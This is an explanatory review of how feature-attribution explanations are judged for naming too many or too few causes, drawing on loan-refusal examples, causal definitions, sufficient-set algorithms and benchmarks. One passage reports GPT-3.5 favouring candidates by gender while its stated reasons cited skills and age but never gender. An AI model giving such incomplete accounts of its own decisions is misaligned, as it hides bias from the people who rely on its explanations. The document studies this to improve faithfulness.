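# Minimality in feature attribution: how explanations are scored down for naming too many causes

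## What does it mean for an explanation to name too many causes?

Feature attribution is the part of explainable artificial intelligence concerned with which pieces of an input were responsible for a model's output. For example, a US creditor that turns down a loan application must give the applicant its "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an attribution method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed for extracting those reasons from a machine learning model. An attribution can fail by leaving out something that mattered or by including something that did not. A list long enough to be sure of including every real cause will usually include many false ones too.

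### Models, features and outputs

A model is a computer program that takes in information and returns an output, such as a number, a category or a passage of text. In machine learning, a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rules by adjusting many internal numbers until the outputs fit past examples. The finished model comes with no explanation of why a given input leads to a given output, so anyone who wants one has to work it out afterwards.

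A feature is one separable part of a model's input. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a public dataset, describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. These include the state of the applicant's checking account, the length of the loan in months, the credit history, the loan amount, the savings, the time in the present job, and whether the applicant has a telephone registered in their own name. A model trained on these records takes one applicant's 20 values and returns "good risk" or "bad risk". In a film review the features could be the words, in a photograph the regions, and in a question to a chatbot the separate facts it mentions.

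Feature attribution explains a single output, such as why this applicant was refused, rather than how the model treats applicants in general. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the user wants to know which features mattered and by how much. The answer gives each feature a number for its share of the credit or blame for the prediction. These numbers always come from comparing the input with a reference, such as an average applicant, and a different reference can give different numbers.

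### Three forms of explanation

The simplest form of explanation is a ranked list of weights. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on the German loan data, leaving out sex, age and foreign-worker status, and computed SHAP values for applicants whom the model rated as bad risks. SHAP, the dominant attribution method for tabular data, averages the change in the prediction when a feature is added to each possible combination of the others. One applicant had a predicted risk of 70%, against a cut-off of 25%. The three largest weights were for the length of the loan (48 months, compared with an average of about 18 for approved applicants), the checking account balance and the credit history. The first two counted against approval, while the credit history counted in favour of it.

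For texts and images the usual form is a mask, a map with one value per word or pixel. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each feature a value λ between 0 and 1 and build an altered input:

altered input = λ × original + (1 − λ) × filler

The filler is uninformative, such as the blank padding that language models learn to ignore. A word with λ near 1 stays, and a word with λ near 0 almost disappears. An optimisation procedure then searches for a mask that hides as much as possible while keeping the model's score for its original answer high. One example is a long review of the Eddie Murphy comedy *Life*, which a classifier had labelled positive. The method returns the review with the passages that supported the label marked.

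The third form is a list of factors in ordinary language. A language model can turn feature weights from another system into prose, or the model that gave the answer can give its own reasons. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used the first method in a credit-scoring system, reasoning that neither a loan officer nor an applicant reads a row of signed decimals. A small language model received the four strongest drivers and wrote two or three sentences. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compare the two methods, using fixed templates ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") for the first and self-generated rationales for the second. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), a study in which language models judged loan applications, treats their stated reasons as unverified claims that need checking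 against SHAP.

The features an explanation names are harder to count when it is written in prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the refusal letter for the applicant with the 48-month loan. The letter gives loan length and account balance as reasons for the refusal and mentions credit history as a point in the applicant's favour. Its closing advice suggests asking for less than 5,096 marks, although the loan amount was not among the three top-ranked features in the prompt. The letter names two, three or four features, depending on whether credit history and loan amount are counted.

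### From weights to a named set

An explanation's *named set* is the set of features it presents as causes of the output. If the explanation is a list of factors in words, the named set can be read from it more or less directly. If it is a row of weights, someone has to choose a cutoff for which features count as named, because the row has an entry for every feature and few of the entries have to be exactly zero.

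The most common rule, top k, ranks the features by weight and keeps the first k. *Learning to Explain* (2026) applies it to individual words and sets k to the average number of words that annotators marked as important in each dataset. That gives 3 words for film-review sentences, 15 for sentences that test grammar and 9 for hate-speech posts. The rule makes different methods comparable, but k then reflects the annotators and not the model. If a model's prediction for a long sentence depended on a single word, the grammar setting would still allow 15. If a sentence has fewer words than k, the rule marks every word.

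The alternative is to use a threshold. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) turns each weight into a 1 if it reaches the threshold and a 0 otherwise, then compares the resulting table with the correct one. This lets the length of the list vary from case to case, but someone still has to choose the threshold. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) avoids that choice by trying every distinct weight as the threshold and scoring the whole series of sets of named causes.

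A short cut-off can leave out important causes, as Shanklin and colleagues show with an invented loan applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method credits each factor in the pair with 2, so a notice with two reasons lists only delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by the full 4. A notice with four reasons would have included them all.

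An explanation is *dense* if its named set, or its mask, covers a large share of the features. Density alone is not a fault, because the model may have used most of its input. Whether a dense explanation names too many causes depends on how many features the model used.

### What counts as a real cause

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a factor by replacing or removing it, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the answer flips. In this report, a *mover* (not an established term) is a feature that changes the model's output when it is changed. A feature can have a large weight without being a mover. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, and that interpreting the results as the effects of an intervention requires further assumptions that users rarely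 state.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a language model must say which of two candidates is more likely to get a job that requires punctuality. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man with three years' experience who arrives on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years' experience who arrives five minutes late. The model picks A and rates the influence of each factor on its choice, giving 0.9 to the job requirements, 0.7 to the lateness, 0.3 to the wording of the question, 0.1 to the candidates' identity and 0 to their qualifications. The true values in the example are 1 for the job requirements, 1 for the wording and 0 for everything else. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model's explanation names the job requirements and the lateness as causes. The job requirements are a true cause, but the lateness is not, and the explanation omits the other true cause, the wording.

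Shanklin and colleagues define *faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful explanation therefore includes a factor the model used even if that factor seems irrelevant. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), holds lenders to the same standard. If the age of the applicant's car was an actual reason for refusal, the notice must include it, even if its link with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

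*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) splits faithfulness into two requirements. Both concern the named set, the facts that an explanation cites, which the paper calls the credit set. An explanation is *sound* if every fact in that set had a causal effect on the answer, and *complete* if every fact outside it had none. An explanation that names too many causes is therefore unsound, because it cites facts that had no effect. The paper concentrates on incompleteness, and illustrates it with an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. The model chose the younger candidate, a woman, in 74% of trials. When the genders were swapped, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender, so they were incomplete. The paper's remedy is to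 delete the uncited facts from the question and ask the model again.

An explanation can be trivially sound by naming no features, or trivially complete by naming all of them. "Complete" has a different meaning in the attribution literature that Sarpong and Commey survey, where it means that the weights add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. This constrains the sum of the weights but doesn't determine which features belong on the list.

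Soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing, so evaluators mostly use graded versions:

- *Precision* is the share of named features that are movers. A sound explanation has precision 1.
- *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of movers that the explanation names. A complete explanation has recall 1.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of non-movers that the explanation names.
- The *base rate* is the share of all features that are movers. It describes the model's behaviour on the input and is the same for every explanation of that output.

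Some scores, such as F1 and phi, merge several of these quantities into one number.

### Four explanations of one refusal

An invented loan model has 20 features, labeled as in the German dataset. It turns down an applicant for whom exactly two features, the length of the loan and the checking account balance, are movers. The base rate is 2 in 20, or 0.1. Explanation A names those two. Explanation B names only the length of the loan. Explanation C names both and adds eight features that did nothing: the purpose of the loan, savings, employment, property, housing, number of existing credits, type of job and telephone. Explanation D names all 20.

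| Explanation | Features named | Movers among them | Precision | Recall | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | no | yes |
| D | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | no | yes |

D lists every column, so it tells the applicant nothing about why they were refused. It could be copied from the column headings without running the model, and every other applicant would receive the same letter. The German columns include the applicant's sex and foreign-worker status, so D presents both as reasons for the refusal, although in this example they were not. A lender whose model did penalise women could send an identical notice. This defeats one purpose that Shanklin and colleagues find in the legislative history of these notices, which is to discourage discrimination by making creditors state the basis of their decisions.

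C is somewhat better. An applicant who trusts it to be complete can ignore the ten features it leaves out. But changing eight of the ten it names will make no difference, and C doesn't show which eight. Someone who changed the listed features one at a time in random order would need between three and four attempts on average to find one that made a difference, compared with seven for D. Each attempt might mean building up savings or finding another job. *Why Not?* (2026), a paper on explanations for mission-planning software, describes how extraneous constraints in an explanation similarly obscure the decisive ones.

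American lending rules address both kinds of error. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", which counts against C and D. It also forbids leaving out any principal reason, and B may well break that rule. An applicant given B could shorten the loan, which by the definition of a mover would change the model's output, without ever learning that the account balance also mattered.

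The eight idle entries in C matter more to some readers than to others. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a loan applicant needs a list free of false positives, because the applicant will act on it and expect the output to change. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions might prefer a list closer to C, because an expert can discard a spurious entry but cannot follow up a real one that the list omits.

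## What makes an explanation minimal, and why want one that is?

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the standard example of an explanation that includes an irrelevant factor. A man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Salmon was attacking the theory that explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. No man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, and this man took them regularly, so on that theory the pills explain why he is not pregnant. But they don't explain it, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

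In the invented refusal letter with ten reasons, the applicant's telephone is like the pills in Salmon's example. The refusal follows from a list that includes the telephone, but it would have followed without it. Salmon's example only counts against factors that made no difference, though. If all ten features had mattered, the example would give no reason to prefer a list of two.

### Minimality clauses in definitions of cause

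Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl put a guard against padding into the definition of a cause itself. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), a set of facts is an *actual cause* of an outcome (a cause in the particular case, not in general) if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Some change to the facts changes the outcome, possibly with other variables held at chosen values. A further check ensures that the original facts still produce the outcome in those conditions.
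3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Without the third condition, an explanation could include unnecessary features. If shortening a 48-month loan would reverse a refusal, then changing both the loan length and the telephone feature could reverse it too, so the pair would meet the second condition, as would the list of all 20 features. Halpern's 2016 revision holds other variables fixed only at their actual values but keeps the minimality clause, as Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*.

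Under some definitions, the minimality clause rules out any cause with more than one member. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proves this for definitions in which a cause guarantees the outcome when combined with certain background facts, and the background facts alone do not. Suppose a cause has two parts, X and Y. If either part guarantees the outcome when combined with the background, the other is unnecessary. If neither does, Y can be counted as part of the background, and adding X then guarantees the outcome. Either way, one part qualifies as a cause by itself, so the pair is not minimal.

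These clauses limit what goes into each cause, but not how many causes an outcome has. A refusal could have ten separate causes, each consisting of one feature, and a letter naming all ten would still satisfy every minimality clause.

### How people count causes

Another argument for short explanations is that people prefer them. In an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, 96% of participants chose a one-cause explanation over a two-cause explanation. But they might have been counting every cause mentioned, or only the *root* causes, which the explanation leaves unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo later designed cases in which the two counts differ, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*.

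Participants in the first experiment played doctors on an alien planet. Some learned about a chain, where Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes two symptoms. Others learned about a diamond, where Hummel's can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, and the symptoms appear only if an alien has both. In both structures, the intermediate diseases can also arise without Hummel's. Participants then chose the most satisfying explanation for a patient with the symptoms. The fuller explanation included Hummel's disease, and the shorter one said that the patient did not have it.

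| Structure | Fuller explanation | Shorter explanation | Chose the fuller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 causes, 1 root | 1 cause, 1 root | 44% |
| Diamond | 3 causes, 1 root | 2 causes, 2 roots | 83% |

If people counted all causes, they would have preferred the shorter explanation in both structures. Instead, they were split on the chain, where both explanations have the same number of root causes, and strongly favoured the longer explanation in the diamond, where it has fewer root causes. The sample was small, since only 36 of the 68 participants remained after reading checks. An obvious alternative is that participants thought two diseases were unlikely to arise together by chance.

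The second experiment, with 291 people in the analysis, addressed that rival account by showing participants how often the diseases occurred together in 120 aliens. The frequencies ranged from three to one in favour of the shorter explanation to three to one against it. Choices followed the frequencies for the chain, but for the diamond people chose as if they had started out 69% confident in the one-root explanation (95% confidence interval 60% to 76%). They favoured it more than the frequencies warranted only when the frequencies were even or favoured the other explanation. Later experiments in the paper found that committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted people's memory of what they had observed.

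This is mixed support for minimal feature lists. A bare list gives no links between its items, so each one counts as a root, and a longer list is less simple by either measure. But an explanation can also get longer by adding a cause that ties others together, such as a job loss that ran down both the savings and the account balance, and people seem to like explanations that are longer in this way. The second experiment also shows that people will stick to a simple explanation against the evidence, which is a reason to expect readers to believe a short list even if it is incorrect.

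Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, argue that causal explanations cannot in general come down to a few root causes. Their alternative is to measure what each extra cause adds. In one example, four events occur in a row, each possible only if the previous one happened. The first has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The second then follows for certain, the third with probability 1 in 1,000, and the fourth with probability 1 in 100. The fourth event therefore has an overall probability of 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. The score for a choice of root causes is:

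score = 1 − log P(whole chain, if the root causes are made to happen) / log P(last event)

Naming the first and third events as root causes leaves only the fourth, a 1-in-100 step, to chance, so the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Adding the fourth raises the score to 1, but adding the second doesn't raise it at all. The second is therefore unnecessary as a root cause, however long the list is. Whether to include the fourth depends on how much detail the reader wants, and Haghighat and Janzing let the analyst set that threshold.

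### Sufficient sets

Computer scientists usually define minimality through sufficiency. Let *f* be a model, *x* an input and *S* a set of features. In the definition that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, *S* is *sufficient* for the output *f*(*x*) if

*f*(features in *S* as in *x*, all other features as in *z*) = *f*(*x*), for every possible input *z*.

A set of features *S* is sufficient if fixing their values determines the output, whatever values the other features take. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that the whole input is always sufficient. Adding features to a sufficient set also never makes it insufficient. By this definition, the refusal letter that listed all 20 columns was a sufficient explanation for every applicant, so sufficiency is of little use without some limit on size.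 Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that more than nine features is probably too many for a human reader, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how many items people can hold in immediate memory, though that is only indirect evidence about explanations.

The limit on size comes in two strengths. A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if dropping any of its members makes it insufficient. It is *minimum-size* if no sufficient set has fewer members. A minimum-size set is always subset-minimal, but not the other way round. Take a model that returns 1 if A is 1, or if B and C are both 1, and an input in which all three are 1:

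| Set | Sufficient? | Subset-minimal? | Minimum-size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | yes | yes | yes |
| {B, C} | yes | yes | no |
| {A, B} | yes | no, B can go | no |
| {B} | no | – | – |

A subset-minimal explanation can still be dense. If the condition on B and C instead covered 19 of the model's 20 features, one subset-minimal explanation could name all 19 while another named just one.

A feature is a mover if and only if every sufficient set contains it. A set that leaves out a mover can't be sufficient, because changing that mover would change the output. If a feature is not a mover, all the other features together form a sufficient set without it. In the example above, the sufficient sets {A} and {B, C} have no member in common, so none of the three features is a mover.

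The relation depends on trying every possible value for the features outside the set. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser definition, in which the other features are removed. In one of its examples, a model adds up the scores for three aspects of a beer and caps the total at 1. A review calls the appearance amazing (+1), the smell good (+0.6) and the taste bad (−0.6). The words "amazing" and "appearance" alone give the full score of 1, so they form a minimal set. But by the model's rules, deleting only the word "good" lowers the score to 0.4. The word is therefore a mover, but the minimal set leaves it out because its +0.6 cancels the −0.6 for taste.

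### Finding a minimal set

A simple procedure called greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Choose one feature and free it, so that it can take any value.
3. Check whether the output could now change. If it could, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

The features still fixed at the end form the set. One pass is enough because freeing more features only gives the output more ways to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed at an early step still has to stay fixed at the end. The result depends on the order in which the features are tried. In the A, B, C example, starting with A gives {B, C}, and starting with C and then B gives {A}.

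For 20 features, the procedure needs 20 checks, and how long each check takes depends on the model. For a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer, a program can follow every branch that is consistent with the fixed features and check whether they all end in the same answer.

A minimum-size set is much harder to find, because the search has to rule out every smaller set. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible sets, and each further feature doubles that. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees and in a harder class still for neural networks. A method that was fast for every decision tree would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Neural networks are harder because the search for a set contains a second search, for values of the other features that would change the output.

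A sufficient set of features is easy to find for a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The method ranks the features by how strongly they support the output, then adds them from the top until the set is sufficient. One example in the paper has five features with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, a threshold of 5 and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Fixing the first feature alone preserves the output for half of the possible combinations of the others. Fixing the third as well raises this to 7/8, and fixing the fourth too guarantees the output.

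An explanation that guarantees the output can need many more features than one that makes it almost certain. Another of their examples is a linear model with 1,000 features, all equal to 1, and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and the other 999 have weight 1 each. Every sufficient set needs the first feature and at least 250 others. But if the other features take random values, the first feature alone preserves the output with a probability above 0.999999. Accepting that risk cuts the explanation from 251 features to one.

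Greedy deletion no longer works reliably once an explanation only has to hold with some probability. In the five-feature example, fixing nothing preserves the output with probability 1/4, but fixing the fifth feature, which counts against the output, lowers this to 3/16. Because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability, a feature that cannot be dropped by itself may be droppable together with another. For decision trees, even finding a subset-minimal set becomes NP-hard.

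Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem for linear models by letting the requested probability vary slightly. A bank customer who wants an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would hardly mind if it held for 94.9997%. Their algorithm picks a random target from a narrow band around the requested probability and finds a smallest set of features that meets it, using random samples to estimate the probabilities. Its running time grows slightly faster than the number of features. They report that a comparable method is unlikely to exist for decision trees.

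Bassan and colleagues obtained better results for global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour averaged over many inputs. Adding a feature to a global explanation never lowers its score, so an algorithm can find a subset-minimal one in polynomial time, even for neural networks if the average is over a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, fast methods can also come within a constant factor of the minimum size. Neither result carries over to explanations of single outputs, such as a loan refusal. For these, they prove that no fast method can guarantee to come within any bounded factor of the minimum.

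### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose that a model returns 1 if A or B is 1, and that both are. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with high debts or a low income, and an applicant might have both. The methods described so far disagree about what caused the output:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Change one feature at a time | neither A nor B is a mover |
| Subset-minimal sufficient sets | {A} and {B}, as alternatives |
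| Smallest set whose change alters the output | {A, B} |
| Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition | A and B, as two separate causes |
| Halpern's 2016 definition | {A, B}, as one joint cause |
| Shapley values | half the credit each |

The two definitions of actual cause differ because the 2005 version allows B to be held at 0, a value it did not have, and with B at 0, changing A changes the output. The 2016 version only allows B to be held at its actual value, 1.

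The Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP, are a half each because whichever of A and B comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. If the model had required both, the second would have added 1 instead, and the averages would have been the same. As Camburu and colleagues note, one therefore cannot tell from equal Shapley values whether both features were needed or either was enough. Their example is the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing", where either adjective, together with "Tastes", is enough for the model's score. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective. The minimal sets, "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing", show that the adjectives are interchangeable, but only if the reader sees both sets, and many methods return just one.

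{A, B} is not a minimal sufficient set, because either feature alone is enough for a refusal. But the applicant needs to know about both, because they have to change both to get the loan. If told only about the high debts, they could pay them off and be refused again for the low income. Ideally, the explanation would also note that either feature was enough for a refusal. Scoring by movers doesn't settle whether naming both is over-inclusive, because neither feature is a mover, so {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have a precision of 0.

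The answer can also depend on steps inside the system that its inputs and outputs don't reveal. Urbaniak and colleagues describe an invented Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. From outside, the bank's rule looks like "reject if not male or if credit is bad", which is the A-or-B case with both present. But the bank never looked at Alice's credit, so naming it as a cause would be wrong. Halpern's 2016 definition correctly identifies her gender as the cause if the credit check is included as a separate step, because Alice did not fail a credit check and a man who had not failed one would have got the loan. SHAP divides the responsibility roughly equally between gender and credit. Naming both would be reasonable at a second bank that checked everyone's credit and rejected applicants on either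 ground.

The disagreement grows with more redundancy. In the 1,000-feature linear model, only the first feature is a mover. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ minimal sufficient sets, each with 251 features, and every feature belongs to at least one of them. An evaluator could therefore defend 1, 251 or 1,000 as the number of features that mattered.

### Scoring answers when several are right

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on small automata, which read inputs step by step, change state and produce outputs. Because the rules are fully known, a program can work out which inputs each output required. In one example, a bot handles proposed changes to a codebase. On the first day, the tests pass, a reviewer approves, and the change proceeds. Both inputs were necessary. On the second day, the tests fail, nobody approves, and the bot puts the change on hold.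 The correct answer for that day is that no input was necessary, because any input would have led to a hold from the state the bot was in.

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the minimal set exactly. DeepSeek R1 got 96.0% of steps right when simulating an automaton forwards, but only 32.1% when naming the necessary inputs on steps that had any. Over 94% of the wrong answers from models without extended reasoning included at least one unnecessary input, compared with 75% to 84% for models with it. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning copied out the full condition for the automaton's move on 73.9% of the steps that had a necessary input.

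Holzer and colleagues equate the minimal set with the set of inputs whose change would alter the output, but the A-or-B case shows that the two can differ. Their answer key lists alternatives where two inputs are interchangeable, but the main scoring accepts only the first. To see how much this mattered, they rescored all 76 combinations of model and test set, accepting any valid alternative. The median change was 0.00 percentage points, and 51 of the 76 did not change at all. The largest gain was 0.45 points over all steps and 2.57 points over the steps with a necessary input.

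The median understates the effect for the better models, because more than half of the 51 unchanged results were scores of zero under both rules, mostly from small models on the steps with a necessary input. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning gained the most, rising from 22.27% to 24.84%, an increase of about a ninth. Most answers were still wrong under the generous rule, because an answer with a surplus input matches none of the alternatives. The strict scoring was somewhat unfair to models that found a different minimal set, but it doesn't explain why models named too many inputs.

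### When a larger set has nothing to gain

Urbaniak and colleagues score a candidate set of causes partly by the probability that the outcome changes when the set's members take randomly chosen alternative values. If this probability never rises as the set grows, a condition called *necessity dilution*, then adding unneeded causes never improves the set's score.

For example, suppose that one yes-or-no feature controls the output and all the others are idle, and that every combination of values other than the actual one is equally likely. For the controlling feature alone, the only alternative is to flip it, so the output changes with probability 1. Adding an idle feature gives three alternatives, and the output changes in two of them. With two idle features it changes in four out of seven. Each idle feature dilutes the effect of the real cause. (Read literally, the definition also covers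 sets of idle features only, and these obviously do gain when the real cause joins them. The proofs only need the condition for sets that can already change the outcome.)

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that if dilution holds, along with some further technical assumptions, even a slight preference for smaller sets ensures that the highest-scoring set is an actual cause in Halpern's 2016 sense, with no surplus members. If part of that set were enough on its own, the part would have at least the same chance of changing the outcome and a larger bonus for its size, so it would have scored higher.

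They list the A-or-B case with both present as one where the condition fails. Changing A alone or B alone never changes the output, but changing the pair does in one of the three alternatives, so the larger set gains from an effect that the smaller sets lack.

A preference for small sets can then hide a real cause. Suppose that A and B are each 1 or 0 with equal probability, and that an investigator knows only that the output was 1. For simplicity, changing a set here means flipping all its members. Flipping the pair changes the output only if both were 1, and flipping A alone changes it only if A was 1 and B was 0. These cases are equally likely, so any bonus for smaller sets ranks {A} above {A, B}. The pair therefore never ranks first, even when both features are 1 and the pair is the actual cause.

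To fix this, Urbaniak and colleagues propose that analysts stop looking for the highest score. For a known situation, an analyst can list every set with a score above zero and discard any that contain a smaller set with a score above zero. The remaining sets are exactly the actual causes, including joint ones such as {A, B}. But this requires going through all the sets, an exponential search that Urbaniak and colleagues designed their sampling method to avoid.

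## How do we know which features really mattered?

Computing an explanation's precision requires a list of the features that really mattered. Evaluators get this list in one of two ways. Some build the data or the model themselves, so they know beforehand which features matter (*planted truth*). Others take a finished model, change one feature at a time and see whether the output changes (*intervention*).

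### Planted truth

The 2018 paper *Learning to Explain* tested a method called L2X on artificial data. Each record held ten random numbers, and in the simplest dataset the label depended only on the product of the first two. The researchers trained a neural network on the records, had L2X and five other methods rank the features, and scored each method by the median rank of the true features. This score rewards a method for ranking true features near the top, but it doesn't count the false ones in a list. Users must also set the number of features L2X selects, and the researchers set it to the true number.

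In *INVASE*, Yoon, Jordon and Schaar called fixed list lengths a key limitation of existing methods and introduced a method that can select a different number of features for each record. They scored it by its true positive rate and its *false discovery rate*, the share of named features that are not real causes (1 minus precision).

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses the same two scores to compare eight methods, including L2X, INVASE and its own method, also called Hide&Seek. Each record holds 11 random numbers. In one dataset, the label depends on the first two numbers if the eleventh is negative, and on the third to the sixth otherwise. Counting the eleventh, three features matter in about half of the records and five in the rest. INVASE found 90% of the real causes, and 4% of the features it named were false. L2X found 44%, with 65% false. Hide&Seek, which, like INVASE,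 sets the number of features it names, found 99%, with 4% false.

These results depended heavily on the amount of training data. With a million records instead of 10,000, L2X found 83% of the causes and its false discovery rate fell to 32%. In a simpler dataset, where only two features matter, SHAP's false discovery rate fell from 36% to 2%. SHAP does not learn from the records, but the model it explains does, so the most likely reason is that the model had learned to rely on the right features. Some of SHAP's apparent errors in the smaller test may have accurately described what a poorly trained model was using.

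### When the model ignores the planted features

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that produced the label from those that influence the model's prediction. Only the second group are movers. With planted data, an evaluator knows which features produced the label but has to assume that the model learned to use them. *Learning to Explain* based that assumption on the network's error rate.

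A benchmark in Katakam's *AGOP-IxG* (2026) shows how unreliable the assumption can be. The data has 20 features, of which five or six determine the label and the rest are noise. SHAP put 16% of its weight on features with no true effect when the rule was linear, and 50% when the rule multiplied features together. For LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, the share rose from 17% to 63%. Katakam scored only the test records that the model classified correctly, because a model that gets a record wrong may have used other features.

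That precaution may not be enough. Katakam added random errors to the labels, yet the network classified every training record correctly, compared with 84% to 92% of the test records. It had probably memorised some of the random errors, and the noise features would have helped it tell those records apart. If so, some of the weight given to the noise features was justified.

Many models can fit the same data about equally well while using different features, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The data alone therefore can't determine which features a trained model uses. For this reason, *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted models, whose rules are known. These models may have little in common with the ones people need explained.

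For images, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) keeps the trained model but tries to give it only one useful feature. The images show circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, against crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scene does not predict the shape, so an explanation that highlights the scene is almost certainly wrong. In a photograph of a bird, however, the model may well use the background, so an outline of the bird would be an unreliable standard for judging explanations.

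### Removing a part and measuring the drop

Intervention needs no assumption about what the model learned. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score for an input *x*, the importance of a part *j* is

importance of *j* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *j* removed or altered)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues combine this with artificial data. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with separable parts such as beak, wings and tail, and reduce the birds to silhouettes. Removing a wing from a real photograph leaves a gap that has to be filled, and the model may react to the filling. In these images, a removed wing leaves only plain background, and the training images already include birds with missing parts. The answer key is valid even for a bad model, because it describes what the model does.

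Their test of explanation methods on tabular data shows how much the answer key depends on the size of the change. Each of three features takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the key records what happens when a feature drops by one step. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible agreement with the key, the plain gradient method scored 0.98, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. But a gradient is the effect of a very small change, which is almost exactly what the key measures, while SHAP and LIME, as configured in this test, compare each value with 0. If the key had used a larger change, the methods could have ranked differently.

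### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, used interventions to test the reasons that language models give for their own decisions. Let *M* be the model, *x* the input and *y* the original decision. Each feature *f* gets two scores, estimated from *n* trials:

necessity: PN(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*M*(*x* with only *f* changed) ≠ *y*]

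sufficiency: PS(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*M*(*x* with only *f* kept) = *y*]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so each score is a share of trials. If changing a client's age alters the decision in two of three trials, age has a necessity score of 2/3. A mover is a feature with high necessity. The sufficiency score is far weaker than the guarantee in the formal definition of a sufficient set, because it is computed using only one way of blanking out the other features.

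The study, by researchers at the bank BNY, had two tasks. In the first, a model read one of 100 invented client profiles with 18 features, such as age, assets and financial goals, and chose the best of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each of the 100 prompts contained an ordinary request plus three or four risky passages, each from a different category, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. The study tested five models, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4. The total of eight counts GPT-5.4 four times, once for each level of reasoning effort.

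Every model had to choose exactly three features from a fixed list of names and rank them by influence. In the advisor task, asking again changed about 93% of the list positions when models could use their own words, compared with about 24% when the names were fixed. Pawar and colleagues then ran three trials per intervention, for uncited as well as cited features. To test necessity, they replaced a client feature with a very different value or deleted a risky passage. To test sufficiency, they marked the other 17 client features as unknown or deleted the other risky passages.

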